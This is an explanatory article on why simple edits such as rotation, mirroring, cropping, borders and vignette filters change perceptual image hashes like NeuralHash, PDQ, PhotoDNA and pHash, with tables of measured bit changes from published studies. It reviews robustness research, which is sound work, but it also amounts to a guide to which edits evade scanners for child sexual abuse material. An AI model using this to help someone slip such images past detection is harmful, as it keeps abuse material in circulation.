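# Rotation, cropping and other simple edits that defeat neural image hashes

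## How does a system decide that two images are the same picture?

An image fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a picture to find copies of it later. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a paper from Britain's communications regulator, describes the use of these codes in searching for images, removing duplicates from databases, and catching known illegal or harmful pictures when somebody uploads them again to online platforms.

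Older fingerprints come from image processing that engineers designed by hand. Newer, learned fingerprints come from a neural network, a program that gets its settings from training on many examples. Both kinds can fail on ordinary changes, such as turning a photograph on its side, mirroring it, trimming its edges or putting a frame round it. Any person will still recognise the photograph, but its fingerprint may change so much that the system no longer connects the copy with the original.

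"The same picture" has a narrow meaning in this field. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, but near-identical photographs of two different hamburgers may well match. Apple (2021), in a security review of its own fingerprint, NeuralHash, likewise described an algorithm that checks whether one image is a resized, cropped or converted version of another, rather than classifying what it shows. A fingerprinting system can therefore find only copies of pictures that somebody has already given it.

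### Exact and approximate matching

The strictest fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a fixed-length code computed from the bytes of a file. In *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (2021), Farid ran a widely used hash function, MD5, on a one-line text file, then changed the first letter from a capital A to a lowercase one and ran it again. The first code begins 7b2cc72c and the second begins 6df033f2, and the remaining characters have no visible relation either. Because of this sensitivity, which cryptographers call the avalanche effect, two codes can only usefully be checked for equality. A match is almost certainly correct, but a copy with one altered pixel, or with its metadata removed, will not match.

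A perceptual hash should give similar codes to pictures that look alike, so a program can measure how far apart two codes are and accept a small difference. Farid starts with a deliberately crude example that averages the red, green and blue values over the whole picture and uses those three numbers as the code. His photograph of a welder has the code (92, 88, 73). A resized or recompressed copy might have the code (91, 88, 73), which is close enough to accept as the same picture.

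Unlike much better fingerprints, this crude code stays the same after a quarter turn, because the pixels are all still there. But it is nearly useless for telling pictures apart, since there are only about 16.8 million possible codes and any two pictures with the same average colour share one. Farid's next version divides the picture into a grid of 36 blocks and averages each block separately, which gives vastly more possible codes. This code depends on where each patch of colour sits in the frame, so rotating or cropping the picture can change it.

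### NeuralHash, step by step

Apple presented NeuralHash in August 2021 as part of a plan, later withdrawn, to check photos bound for its iCloud storage service against known child sexual abuse material. The aim, according to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), was for an image to keep the same hash after someone slightly cropped it, resized it or converted it to black and white. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026) that the software is still on all Apple devices and that Apple has not disclosed its current purpose.

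Because the software sits on people's own machines, outsiders could extract and study it. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues took a copy from a Mac and described the whole calculation in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021). But Apple said the code then circulating was a generic version and not the final one for the iCloud scanner, as MacRumors reported in *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021). Measurements on the extracted code are therefore solid evidence about that code but somewhat weaker evidence about the scanner, which Apple never launched.

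The system first resizes the picture to a square of 360 × 360 pixels, whatever its original proportions, and rescales the colour values to lie between −1 and 1. Each pixel has three colour values, so the resized picture consists of 388,800 numbers.

Those numbers go into a neural network with about 1.8 million parameters, the values set during training. The network is a modified version of MobileNetV3, a compact design. It outputs an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that can be thought of as the picture's position in a 128-dimensional space. Training on pairs of images, some of them a picture and its edited copy, pushed the network towards giving similar pictures similar embeddings. Apple did not publish the training data or exact objective, so outsiders cannot check which edits those pairs contained.

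The last step turns the embedding into bits. NeuralHash has a fixed table of numbers that defines 96 flat dividing surfaces, or planes, through the 128-dimensional space. Each plane cuts the space in two, and each bit of the hash records which side of one plane the embedding lies on. Write z for the embedding of picture x, and bᵢ for the list of 128 numbers that defines plane i. The program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which gives the dot product bᵢ · z. Then:

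hᵢ(x) = 1 if bᵢ · z > 0, and hᵢ(x) = 0 otherwise.

Doing this for all 96 planes gives a hash of 96 bits, or 12 bytes. This type of method is called locality-sensitive hashing because nearby points tend to get the same bits. Only the sign of each dot product matters, so the hash depends on the embedding's direction and not its length. For example, doubling every number in the embedding would leave the hash unchanged.

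To compare two hashes, a program counts the positions at which they differ. This count is the Hamming distance. Struppek and colleagues divide it by the number of bits, k, to get a share between 0 and 1:

δ(x, x′) = (1/k) × the sum over all i of |hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x′)|

Two 96-bit hashes that differ in 12 places have a Hamming distance of 12, or 0.125 as a share.

A toy example has an embedding of two numbers and three planes, which in two dimensions are straight lines through the origin. Suppose that b₁ = (1, 1), b₂ = (1, −1) and b₃ = (1, −2), and that the original picture has the embedding (0.6, 0.5). Two edited copies have slightly different embeddings.

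| Picture | Embedding z | b₁ · z | b₂ · z | b₃ · z | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.6, 0.5) | 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 110 |
| Copy A | (0.5, 0.6) | 1.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 | 100 |
| Copy B | (0.7, 0.4) | 1.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 110 |

Both copies moved the same distance from the original, about 0.14. Copy A crossed the second line, where the two numbers in the embedding are equal, so its middle bit flipped and its Hamming distance from the original is 1 out of 3. Copy B moved in the opposite direction and crossed no lines, so its hash stayed the same. A small movement can therefore flip a bit if the embedding started close to a plane, but another movement of the same size can leave the hash unchanged. With 96 planes, the number of flipped bits depends somewhat less on chance, and a big movement will usually cross many planes.

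Some bits are so close to flipping that they can change without any edit to the image. The security blog Educated Guesswork quotes a developer's warning that different Apple devices can produce hashes that differ by a few bits for the same image. Neural networks calculate with rounded numbers, the rounding depends on the hardware, and the small errors add up over more than 200 layers.

### Two hand-designed hashes: PDQ and PhotoDNA

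Researchers often test NeuralHash alongside PDQ, which Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) announced as free, public code. *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning* (Twenning, Baier and Göbel, 2023) describes its steps. PDQ keeps only a picture's brightness and shrinks it to 64 × 64 pixels. It then uses the discrete cosine transform, a standard mathematical operation, to rewrite the picture as a sum of wave patterns running from broad to fine. PDQ keeps a 16 × 16 block of values for the broadest patterns (the low spatial frequencies) and discards the fine detail. Each of the 256 values becomes 1 if it is above the block's median and 0 otherwise, giving a 256-bit hash.

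Microsoft developed PhotoDNA with Farid in 2009, and many large platforms use it to find child sexual abuse material. Its hash is much longer, at 1,152 bits, and Microsoft has never published the design. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) gives a likely account based on public information. In this account, the program shrinks the picture to 26 × 26 grey pixels, divides it into 36 overlapping squares, and for each square separately adds up how strongly the brightness rises and falls horizontally and vertically. The four sums per square give 144 numbers between 0 and 255. Programs usually compare these by Euclidean (straight-line) distance rather than by counting differing bits. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gives a mathematical description of a function whose outputs were identical to PhotoDNA's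 on a large set of test images.

### The registry, the threshold and two ways to be wrong

To recognise certain pictures, a service computes a fingerprint of each one in advance and stores the fingerprints in a registry. When a new picture arrives, the service computes its fingerprint and looks for a close enough entry. The service does not need to keep the originals, as Facebook pointed out when it released PDQ, and organisations can share fingerprints without sharing the pictures. Both are important when possessing the pictures is a crime.

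The matching threshold is the largest distance between two hashes at which the system still declares a match. For PDQ, the hashes of two unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 of their 256 bits, the same as two strings of coin flips. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test by police and university researchers in Australia, reports that the developers recommend counting a distance of 30 or less as a match. A copy's hash can therefore differ from the original's in up to about 12 per cent of its bits and still match.

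Any threshold allows two kinds of error. A missed match is an edited copy that the system fails to link to its original, and a false match is an unrelated picture that the system links to a registry entry. Raising the threshold catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches, and lowering it does the reverse. Farid treats this trade-off as inherent, one that each service has to settle according to which error it can better tolerate. Both errors are serious in child protection. Steinebach notes that a false match can lead to an innocent person being accused, while a missed match leaves abuse material in circulation.

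Apple's planned scanner used the strictest possible threshold, zero, meaning that two NeuralHashes had to be equal to match, according to Educated Guesswork. One flipped bit out of 96 would have been enough to miss a match. The blog describes rounding differences between devices as only a minor operational problem, since Apple could either make the output consistent or add all the likely variants of each hash to the registry. Adding variants is less practical for edits, because the number of variants grows very quickly with the number of bits that might flip.

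The "match threshold" of 30 in Apple's documents is unrelated to PDQ's 30. It is approximately how many matching photographs an account needed before Apple could decrypt and review any of them.

This strictness gave Apple a low rate of false matches. It compared 100 million ordinary photographs with the hashes from an American child-protection organisation's collection and found three false matches. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's tests on photographs of faces give a reason to be careful with that figure. They found several pairs of clearly different pictures with identical hashes after about 2¹⁶ evaluations, or roughly 65,000. If the 96 bits behaved like independent coin flips, one would have to hash around 2⁴⁸ images before expecting two to coincide. The two results are compatible, since Apple's photographs were of all sorts and faces resemble one another far more than random photographs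 do. Still, some unrelated pictures already match at a threshold of zero, and a looser threshold that tolerates more edits can only add to them.

### Benign edits and optimised edits

A benign edit is an ordinary change, such as rotating, cropping or saving at lower quality, that keeps the content recognisable and is made without regard to the fingerprint. An optimised edit, or adversarial perturbation, is a change that a program computes to change the fingerprint, and it is usually too faint to see. Optimised edits also defeat learned hashes that have no protection against them, as Struppek and colleagues showed for NeuralHash.

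Steinebach makes much the same distinction, between robustness to the processing that pictures normally go through and security against an attacker who targets the algorithm. He adds that people often overlook that many content-recognition methods were never meant to be secure.

It makes more sense to sort edits by how people produce them than by why, because a quarter turn changes the pixels in the same way whoever makes it, and a test can't measure motive. Dalins and colleagues disagree with classing rotation and cropping as benign. They argue that both alter a picture so much that it is reasonable to treat them as adversarial, meaning that people make them to escape detection. That may often be a fair guess in police casework, but it seems too strong as a general rule, since many people straighten a holiday photo or crop a screenshot without thinking about scanners.

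It is harder to say when an edited image is still "recognisable". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel count a slightly rotated image, or one with a logo on top, as the same picture as long as the underlying scene stays visible. They apply such criteria directly because no existing numerical measure of similarity covers all of them. Dalins and colleagues tested crops that could keep anything from nearly all of the picture to almost none of it. A system that fails to match a crop keeping 95 per cent of a photograph has plainly missed a match, but it is debatable whether a crop keeping 5 per cent is still a copy.

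## Why does rotating or cropping an image change its fingerprint?

NeuralHash takes an image as 388,800 numbers in a fixed order, and rotating or cropping the image changes the numbers in most positions. Any difference that the network doesn't cancel out can move the image's embedding across one of the planes that set the hash's bits, which changes the hash. This is more likely when the embedding lies close to a plane.

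### Before the network: stretching and empty corners

If someone trims 5 per cent off each edge of a photograph, the program stretches the rest back to 360 × 360 pixels, which enlarges everything by about 11 per cent. A detail d pixels from the centre moves out to d/0.9 pixels. The centre stays in place, a detail 90 pixels out moves 10 pixels, and one 162 pixels out moves 18 pixels, to the edge. Trimming only one side also shifts the centre, and it distorts the proportions because the program makes every image square. Adding a frame shrinks the picture towards the middle, and the border fills the outer pixels.

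Rotating an image moves details further the more distant they are from the centre. Turning the 360-pixel square by one degree moves the middle of each edge about 3 pixels, and turning it by 15 degrees moves it about 47. If the frame keeps its size, the picture's corners fall outside it and leave empty triangles, which at 15 degrees cover about a tenth of the frame. Struppek and colleagues filled these gaps with black in all their tests. Other software enlarges the canvas, so the picture shrinks at the resizing step, or trims the edges until no gap remains, which adds a crop to the rotation.

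Quarter turns and mirror flips push nothing out of the frame and leave no gaps to fill. The program squashes every picture into a square, so even with an oblong photograph, the network receives almost exactly the original square, turned or mirrored. If the hash changes after one of these edits, the cause must lie in the network.

### Shifted patterns in a convolutional network

NeuralHash's network is convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, such as a 3 × 3 grid of numbers, across the picture and records how well the pixels match it at each position. The filter is the same everywhere, so if the picture moves 10 pixels to the right, the map of responses does too, a property called equivariance. If a later layer averages the whole map into one number, that number no longer depends on where the pattern was. This stronger property is called invariance. Engineers long assumed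 that this design automatically made networks invariant to shifts.

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) explained why a small shift in an image can change a network's output. Most networks save computation by subsampling, which means some layers keep only every second response in each direction. If a filter responds only when a pattern is exactly under its centre, and the layer keeps only the even positions, the layer will detect the pattern on an even pixel but miss it on an odd one. Shifting the image by one pixel can therefore remove the pattern from the layer's output.

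Repeated subsampling makes this worse, because the factors multiply. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) gives the general rule that, with an overall subsampling factor of s in each direction, only one shift in s² carries through the network exactly. Azulay and Weiss put the factor at 60 for InceptionResNetV2, a large image classifier, so only one shift in 3,600 carries through exactly.

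The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before subsampling, but Azulay and Weiss show why this is not enough in a neural network. A smaller version of their example uses a single row of five pixels. The two columns show the same bright dot in positions one pixel apart. The blur replaces each pixel's value with twice that value plus the values of its two neighbours.

| Step | Dot in position 3 | Dot in position 2 | Totals |
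|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Blur | 0 1 2 1 0 | 1 2 1 0 0 | 4 and 4 |
| Keep positions 2 and 4 | 1 1 | 2 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Set values below 2 to zero | 0 0 | 2 0 | 0 and 2 |

The totals agree until the last step, a nonlinear cut-off of the kind that neural networks apply between layers.

Azulay and Weiss also measured the effect, using six trained classifiers and 1,000 random photographs. When they cut a window out of each photograph and moved the window by one pixel, three of the classifiers changed their label about 6 per cent of the time. When they shrank the photograph into a black frame and moved it by one pixel, the same three changed their label 18 to 20 per cent of the time, and the worst cases approached 30 per cent. But an embedding can move far without changing the label, so these rates don't show how many hash bits would flip.

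Some network designs remove the problem for plain shifts. Azulay and Weiss built a small network without any subsampling that was perfectly shift-invariant, but this approach takes too much computation for large images. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, found a method that needs less. Their layers select which set of positions to keep based on the responses, so the selection moves with the image. The classifier's predictions stayed the same under every shift in their test, with no loss of accuracy.

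That guarantee covers cyclic shifts by whole pixels, in which whatever leaves the frame on one side comes back on the other. A crop is harder to handle because the stretch that follows enlarges everything and moves details by fractions of a pixel, by different amounts in different places. A 3 × 3 filter that matches a pattern at one size may not match it at another, however carefully the network subsamples.

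### Rotated patterns

The network has no built-in symmetry under rotation, not even an approximate one. Suppose a filter has 1, 1, 1 in its top row, zeros in the middle row and −1, −1, −1 in the bottom row. Its response to a patch with two bright rows (ones) above a dark row (zeros) is 3. If the patch is rotated a quarter turn so that the bright part is on the left, the response is 0. The network probably has another filter for vertical edges, but that filter feeds a different set of numbers into the next layer, so the embedding changes unless training has made the later layers respond to both in the same way.

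Engineers can build rotational symmetry into a network by applying every filter in four orientations. *REViT* (2026) lists results for networks with and without this design on microscope images of tissue, which have no natural way up. The ordinary network classified 84.1 per cent of the images correctly and the four-orientation network 87.6 per cent, with about 130,000 parameters each. Such designs restrict how the network can be built, and outsiders have found nothing in NeuralHash to suggest that Apple used one.

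### Vision transformers

Many newer fingerprints come from vision transformers. A transformer cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then adds a code for each patch's position and combines information across patches through a mechanism called self-attention.

*Harmformer* (2024) gives two reasons why transformers do not handle rotation well, even though self-attention by itself does not depend on the order of the patches. Rotation moves pixels rather than whole patches, so the contents of each patch change. The patches also end up in new places, where they receive different position codes.

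Shifting an image can also change its fingerprint, for the same reasons. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) applied random cyclic shifts to pictures and found that two sizes of an existing transformer classifier gave the same answer 83.7 and 91.4 per cent of the time. A cyclic shift moves the pixels pushed off one edge to the opposite edge, so it removes nothing from the picture. The changed answers therefore come mostly from the network's design, along with the new seam where the wrapped edges meet. Their redesigned versions reached 99 per cent or more but needed more computation.

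Rotation probably causes trouble mainly because the network computes different features for a sideways dog than for an upright one, and less because of its position codes. *What DINO saw* (2026) reports an experiment in which DINOv2, a widely used general-purpose vision transformer, divided photographs into labelled regions. Each edit was undone on the network's output before scoring. The score was 0.762 for upright photographs, 0.760 after a cyclic shift and 0.456 after a quarter turn. A version without any position codes did no better with the quarter turn, falling from 0.757 to 0.436.

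How well a fingerprint survives rotation depends on how quickly the embedding of the whole picture changes as the picture turns. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, measured this for four transformers, using printed and handwritten characters on a plain white background so that rotation created no black corners. The embeddings stayed close to the original up to about 30 degrees, then drifted away as the angle grew, with DINOv2's drifting fastest. For some handwritten scripts, similarity to the original fell unevenly, perhaps because certain characters look much the same when turned.

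### The network tolerates what it practised on

If a network's architecture does not cancel the effect of an edit, the network has to learn to ignore that edit during training. NeuralHash's training moved the embeddings of a picture and its edited copy closer together and, according to Struppek and colleagues, moved those of different pictures further apart. A network trained this way learns to ignore only the kinds of edit in its training pairs.

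DINOv2's published training recipe has the network produce matching outputs for different crops of the same photograph, but it includes no rotations. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a large benchmark of fingerprints, cropped product photographs to 70 per cent of each side and searched for the originals among about 99,000 pictures. The small version of DINOv2 ranked the right original first 91 per cent of the time, a good result on an edit it was trained to handle. In the rotation test, embeddings from the same family of networks drifted fastest, but that test used different pictures and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

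Apple has not published how it trained NeuralHash, so Struppek and colleagues had to guess from its behaviour. Changing an image's colour saturation flipped only 1 to 2 per cent of the hash's bits, far fewer than rotating or mirroring it did, so they assume that the training pairs contained mainly colour changes. Apple wanted black-and-white copies to keep the original's hash, which fits the guess, but it wanted the same for slightly cropped copies, so it presumably trained for some cropping as well.

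There are other reasons to be careful with the guess. Doubling the contrast changed about 37 per cent of the bits, as many as flipping the image vertically, which is odd for a network trained on colour changes, unless its training pairs had milder ones. Changing the saturation leaves every edge in place, so a network might produce a similar hash even without training on such changes.

Training on edited images also helps less with images unlike those in the training set. Azulay and Weiss tested classifiers that had all been trained on randomly shifted crops. One-pixel shifts hardly ever changed the answer for photographs that closely resembled the training set, but they changed it almost 30 per cent of the time for the least typical photographs. A fingerprinting model trained on rotated holiday photographs may therefore still do badly on a rotated screenshot.

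### From a moved embedding to flipped bits

The final step turns the embedding into bits, and here there is a simple rule. Let θ be the angle between the embedding of the original and that of the copy, both seen as arrows from the origin. Two arrows always lie in a common flat sheet, however many dimensions the space has. Each dividing plane also passes through the origin, and it cuts the sheet along a straight line. If the plane is random, that line is equally likely to point in any direction, and the possible directions cover 180 degrees, after which the line lies on top of itself again. The two arrows get different bits only if the line passes between them, which is the case for θ of those 180 degrees. So:

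chance that a bit flips = θ / 180°

Charikar (2002) proposed this method in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms* to compare long lists of numbers using short codes. Since every bit has the same chance of flipping, θ/180° is also the expected share of flipped bits in the whole hash.

The rule can also be used in reverse to estimate how far an edit moved the embedding. If 5 per cent of the bits flip, the embedding has moved by about 0.05 × 180 = 9 degrees. Struppek and colleagues found that rotating pictures by one degree flipped slightly more than 5 per cent of the bits. A horizontal flip changed 29 per cent, which corresponds to about 52 degrees. Unrelated pictures should differ in half their bits, or 90 degrees, so by this measure mirroring a picture moves its embedding more than half as far as replacing it with an unrelated one.

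In 128 dimensions, about two thirds of random planes pass within 5 degrees of any given embedding, and the nearest of 96 planes is typically less than a tenth of a degree away. An edit moves the embedding mostly parallel to any one plane, so 9 degrees of movement flips only one bit in twenty. But because the nearest plane is so close, almost any disturbance can flip a bit or two, including rounding differences between devices.

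All of this simplifies NeuralHash, whose 96 planes are fixed. They may well have been randomly generated, since the file that holds them has "seed1" in its name, according to McKeown and Buchanan's *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022). Even so, the rule describes an average over many random planes, so the result for one picture and one set of planes can differ from it.

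The bits an edit flips also depend on how the embeddings are spread. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed 30,000 photographs without people and found that each bit was 1 in between 35 and 65 per cent of them, and that hardly any pairs of bits were related. This is about what random planes should give when embeddings are spread evenly around the origin. With photographs of faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range. The embeddings of faces apparently bunch together, so that some planes pass to one side of nearly all of them and others cut through the middle. Edits to photographs of faces will therefore tend to flip the same few bits, and converting the number of flipped bits into degrees gives only a rough estimate.

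### Why compression does little harm, and why older hashes fail as well

Compression leaves every detail in place and changes pixel values only slightly, mostly in the fine texture. Shrinking the picture to 360 × 360 averages much of that change away. Rescaling matters even less, because the program already resizes every picture, so a half-size copy reaches the network as nearly the same square. In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, all 21 image fingerprints, learned and hand-designed, survived compression and rescaling almost perfectly. The benchmark left out NeuralHash for licensing reasons, but Struppek and colleagues found that moderate compression flipped only about 2 per cent of its bits.

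In the "downsizing" test, more bits flipped as the picture got smaller. But all the edits kept the image at its original dimensions, so the network apparently received a small picture with a black border, which is closer to adding a frame than to ordinary rescaling.

Hand-designed hashes resist compression for much the same reason, and they also fail on rotation, even though they don't use a neural network. A simple one might divide a photograph into a 6 × 6 grid and record 1 for each bright block and 0 for each dark one. If bright sky fills the top half of the photograph and dark ground fills the bottom, a quarter turn moves the bright half to one side. Half of the sky blocks are now dark and half of the ground blocks are bright, so 18 of the 36 bits differ, as many as one would expect between two unrelated pictures. After a half turn, all 36 bits differ.

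Rotation and cropping also change hashes built on wave patterns. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large open collection of images, gives the steps of pHash, the best known of these hashes. It works much like PDQ, but starts from 32 × 32 pixels and produces a code of only 64 bits. A quarter turn makes horizontal stripes vertical and vertical stripes horizontal, so their strengths swap places in the code. A crop to 90 per cent stretches the waves, so a pattern with three cycles across the frame now has 2.7, and some of its strength is recorded under neighbouring patterns.

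Biswas and Blanco-Medina (2021), in *State of the Art*, compared pHash codes before and after editing for 35 test images, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 0.998 after compression, 0.970 after scaling and 0.277 after rotation. In the 2026 benchmark, PDQ never ranked the right original first for crops that kept 70 per cent of each side, and almost never did so after a rotation of 15 degrees.

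## How much do ordinary edits change NeuralHash and the older hashes?

Between 2021 and 2025, several research groups measured how much editing a picture changes its hash. With NeuralHash, PDQ and pHash, the hashes of unrelated pictures differ in about half their bits, so if an edit changes that many, comparing hashes can't distinguish the copy from an unrelated picture.

### NeuralHash on 1.28 million photographs

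In the largest of these tests, from 2021, Struppek and colleagues edited all 1,281,167 training pictures in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to train image classifiers. They rebuilt their copy of NeuralHash, taken from macOS 11.6, in another programming framework to run it on graphics processors. To check the rebuilt version, they hashed 100,000 pictures with it and with a separately extracted copy, and found one differing bit in one hash.

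They made one edit at a time and averaged the results over all the pictures. The last column converts their percentages into bits.

| Edit | Average share of bits changed | Bits out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 1 degree | just over 5% | 5 |
| Rotation by 32 degrees | over 30% | 29 or more |
| Horizontal flip | 29% | 28 |
| Vertical flip | 37% | 36 |
| Shift by 32 pixels both sideways and vertically | about 11% | 11 |
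| Centre crop | grows almost in a straight line with the crop | – |
| Change of hue | 10–15% | 10–14 |
| Change of saturation | 1–2% | 1–2 |
| Doubled contrast | about 37% | 36 |
| Doubled brightness | about 22% | 21 |
| Reduced contrast or brightness | almost none | – |
| Moderate JPEG compression | about 2% | 2 |

The first degree of rotation changed about 5 bits, more than any later degree. The next 31 degrees together added roughly 24, or less than one bit per degree on average. Part of the reason may be that rotating an image by anything other than a quarter turn makes the software recalculate every pixel from its neighbours, which degrades fine detail even when the picture has barely moved.

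Struppek and colleagues write that the hash changed most when an edit removed or added image information, for example by cutting parts out or adding black borders. Their results for flips don't fit this pattern. A vertical flip removes nothing, yet it changed 36 bits, while the shift in the table changed 11. That shift replaced about 17 per cent of the picture with black, if they applied it to the 360-pixel square that the network receives.

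The results for brightness and contrast fit their explanation better. Doubling the brightness turns every value above half the maximum into the same full white, which erases the detail in those areas. Doubling the contrast has a similar effect at both the bright and dark ends. Halving either one squeezes the values closer together but leaves the pattern intact, which is probably why it had so little effect. Milder changes should do less harm. In a newer test with a million AI-generated pictures, *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) found NeuralHash about as robust to changes in brightness and contrast as competing methods.

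The software filled every gap with black, so the "cropped" pictures apparently had a black border. Cropping a photograph normally produces a smaller file without one, so a different study is a better guide to the effect of ordinary cropping.

### NeuralHash next to PDQ and pHash

In 2022, McKeown and Buchanan tested NeuralHash and five hand-designed hashes, including PDQ and pHash, on photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr. They took NeuralHash from version 15.3.1 of the iPhone's software. To get a baseline, they compared each of about a million pictures with 50 others chosen at random. The hashes of unrelated pictures differed in 49.7 per cent of their bits with NeuralHash, 50.0 per cent with PDQ and 49.0 per cent with pHash.

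They then made seven edited versions of 250,000 of the pictures. The table gives the average share of bits that changed and, in brackets, the share of copies whose hash stayed exactly the same.

| Edit | NeuralHash | PDQ | pHash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored left to right | 28.2% (0.1%) | 49.8% (0.002%) | 49.0% (0%) |
| 5% cropped from each side | 6.1% (1.2%) | 32.6% (0%) | 16.9% (0.04%) |
| 30-pixel black border added outside | 7.6% (0.4%) | 39.5% (0%) | 26.6% (0%) |
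| JPEG compression at quality 30 | 0.8% (49.2%) | 0.9% (23.4%) | 0.5% (83.9%) |
| Enlarged to 1.5 times the size | 0.4% (73.6%) | 2.4% (1.6%) | 0.2% (94.0%) |
| 96-pixel Windows thumbnail | 8.1% (1.0%) | 7.2% (0.006%) | 2.5% (39.1%) |
| Logo and text in one corner | 5.5% (3.7%) | 10.3% (0.002%) | 12.3% (4.5%) |

The figures in brackets are a poor way to compare different hashes, because a longer hash has more bits that could flip. Compression changed nearly the same share of bits in PDQ and NeuralHash, but that share is about 2.4 of PDQ's 256 bits and 0.8 of NeuralHash's 96, so far fewer PDQ hashes stayed identical. The figures are more useful for comparing the effects of different edits on the same hash. With NeuralHash, almost half of the copies kept an identical hash after heavy compression, compared with about one in 87 after trimming 5 per cent from each side.

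Cropping and adding borders changed NeuralHash much less than the older hashes. On average, the NeuralHash of a cropped image differed from the original's in about 6 of 96 bits, compared with about 83 of 256 for PDQ. Mirroring was the hardest edit for all three hashes, although the NeuralHash of a mirrored image was still clearly closer to the original's than to a random image's.

NeuralHash was also sensitive to small pictures, even though it resizes every image. Enlarging a photograph by half barely changed the hash, but reducing it to a 96-pixel thumbnail changed 8 per cent of the bits, more than the crop or the border did. The network receives a thumbnail as a blurred enlargement that lacks detail the original had. pHash works from only 32 × 32 pixels and never uses that detail, so losing it had less effect.

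McKeown and Buchanan also found that putting the same black border on unrelated pictures made some of their hashes more alike. The average difference between the hashes fell from 49.0 to 42.8 per cent with pHash and from 50.0 to 47.9 per cent with PDQ, but hardly changed with NeuralHash. With some hashes, a border can therefore make a copy less similar to its original and more similar to other pictures with the same border.

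### What the averages hide

Mirroring a picture changed 28 per cent of its NeuralHash bits on average, but the amount varied widely. The standard deviation was 12.5 percentage points and the distances roughly followed a bell curve, so about two thirds of the mirrored copies differed from their originals by 15 to 39 bits. Around 240 of the 250,000 copies kept exactly the same hash, presumably because those pictures were nearly symmetrical. The largest difference was 67 bits.

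By contrast, PDQ's mirrored copies averaged 49.8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, compared with 3.2 points for unrelated pictures. If mirroring simply scrambled the hash, the two spreads should be about equal.

Mirroring flips close to half of the PDQ bits for almost every picture, and largely the same bits each time, because of the wave patterns PDQ records. Half of these patterns are symmetrical from left to right, so their strengths stay the same in a mirror image. The other half are antisymmetrical, with a bright stripe on one side wherever there is a dark one on the other, so mirroring reverses the sign of their strengths. The median that PDQ uses as its dividing line is usually close to zero, so nearly all of those bits flip. *Beyond Hamming Distance* (McKeown, 2025) mapped which bits remained reliable after mirroring and found them in alternating stripes for both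 PDQ and pHash, but found no such pattern for NeuralHash.

Even mild edits greatly changed the hashes of some pictures. Compression changed less than one bit of NeuralHash on average, but in the worst case it changed a third of the bits. The worst cases for PDQ and pHash were changes of 45 and 47 per cent, which is about how much the hashes of two unrelated pictures differ. McKeown and Buchanan found at least one picture that was handled badly for nearly every combination of hash and edit. They did not sort the pictures by content, so their figures don't show whether screenshots or drawings, say, would do worse than holiday photographs.

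### The same numbers and opposite verdicts

For the horizontal flip, Struppek and colleagues measured 29 per cent and McKeown and Buchanan measured 28. The two tests used different photographs and software from different devices, so their close agreement suggests that neither result is due to the choice of photographs or the way the software was extracted. But Struppek and colleagues concluded that NeuralHash is not robust to many basic edits, while McKeown and Buchanan concluded that it was the least affected of the hashes they tested and that learned hashes may hold up well against unsophisticated users.

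McKeown and Buchanan compared NeuralHash with PDQ, pHash and other hashes, and it does look good next to PDQ and pHash on crops, borders and mirroring. Struppek and colleagues judged it with Apple's planned scanner in mind, where a change of even a few bits matters. Both conclusions seem fair by these different standards, but neither follows from the percentages alone, because the effect of a 6-bit change depends on how many changed bits the matching threshold allows.

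### PhotoDNA

McKeown and Buchanan had to leave out PhotoDNA because Microsoft controls who may use it. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) published what they describe as the first comparison of PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. They used a more recent version of NeuralHash than the earlier studies. Their test was small, with 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four edits: compression, resizing, rotation by a random angle and a vignette filter, which darkens a picture towards its edges.

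They counted how many pictures had more than a given share of their hash bits changed. They considered 30 per cent the most informative cut-off, because the hashes of most pairs of different pictures differ by more than that. Each cell in the table gives the share of pictures with more than 10 per cent of their hash bits changed, then the share with more than 30 per cent changed.

| Edit | PhotoDNA | PDQ | NeuralHash |
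|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 3% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Resizing | 99% / 0% | 27% / 0% | 22% / 0% |
| Vignette filter | 100% / 94% | 88% / 44% | 96% / 57% |
| Rotation | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 96% |

Rotation defeated all three hashes. Madden and colleagues do not give the range of their random angles, so we cannot tell from these figures how much a slight tilt matters. The vignette filter darkens the edges without moving anything in the image, yet it changed more than 30 per cent of NeuralHash's bits in over half of the pictures.

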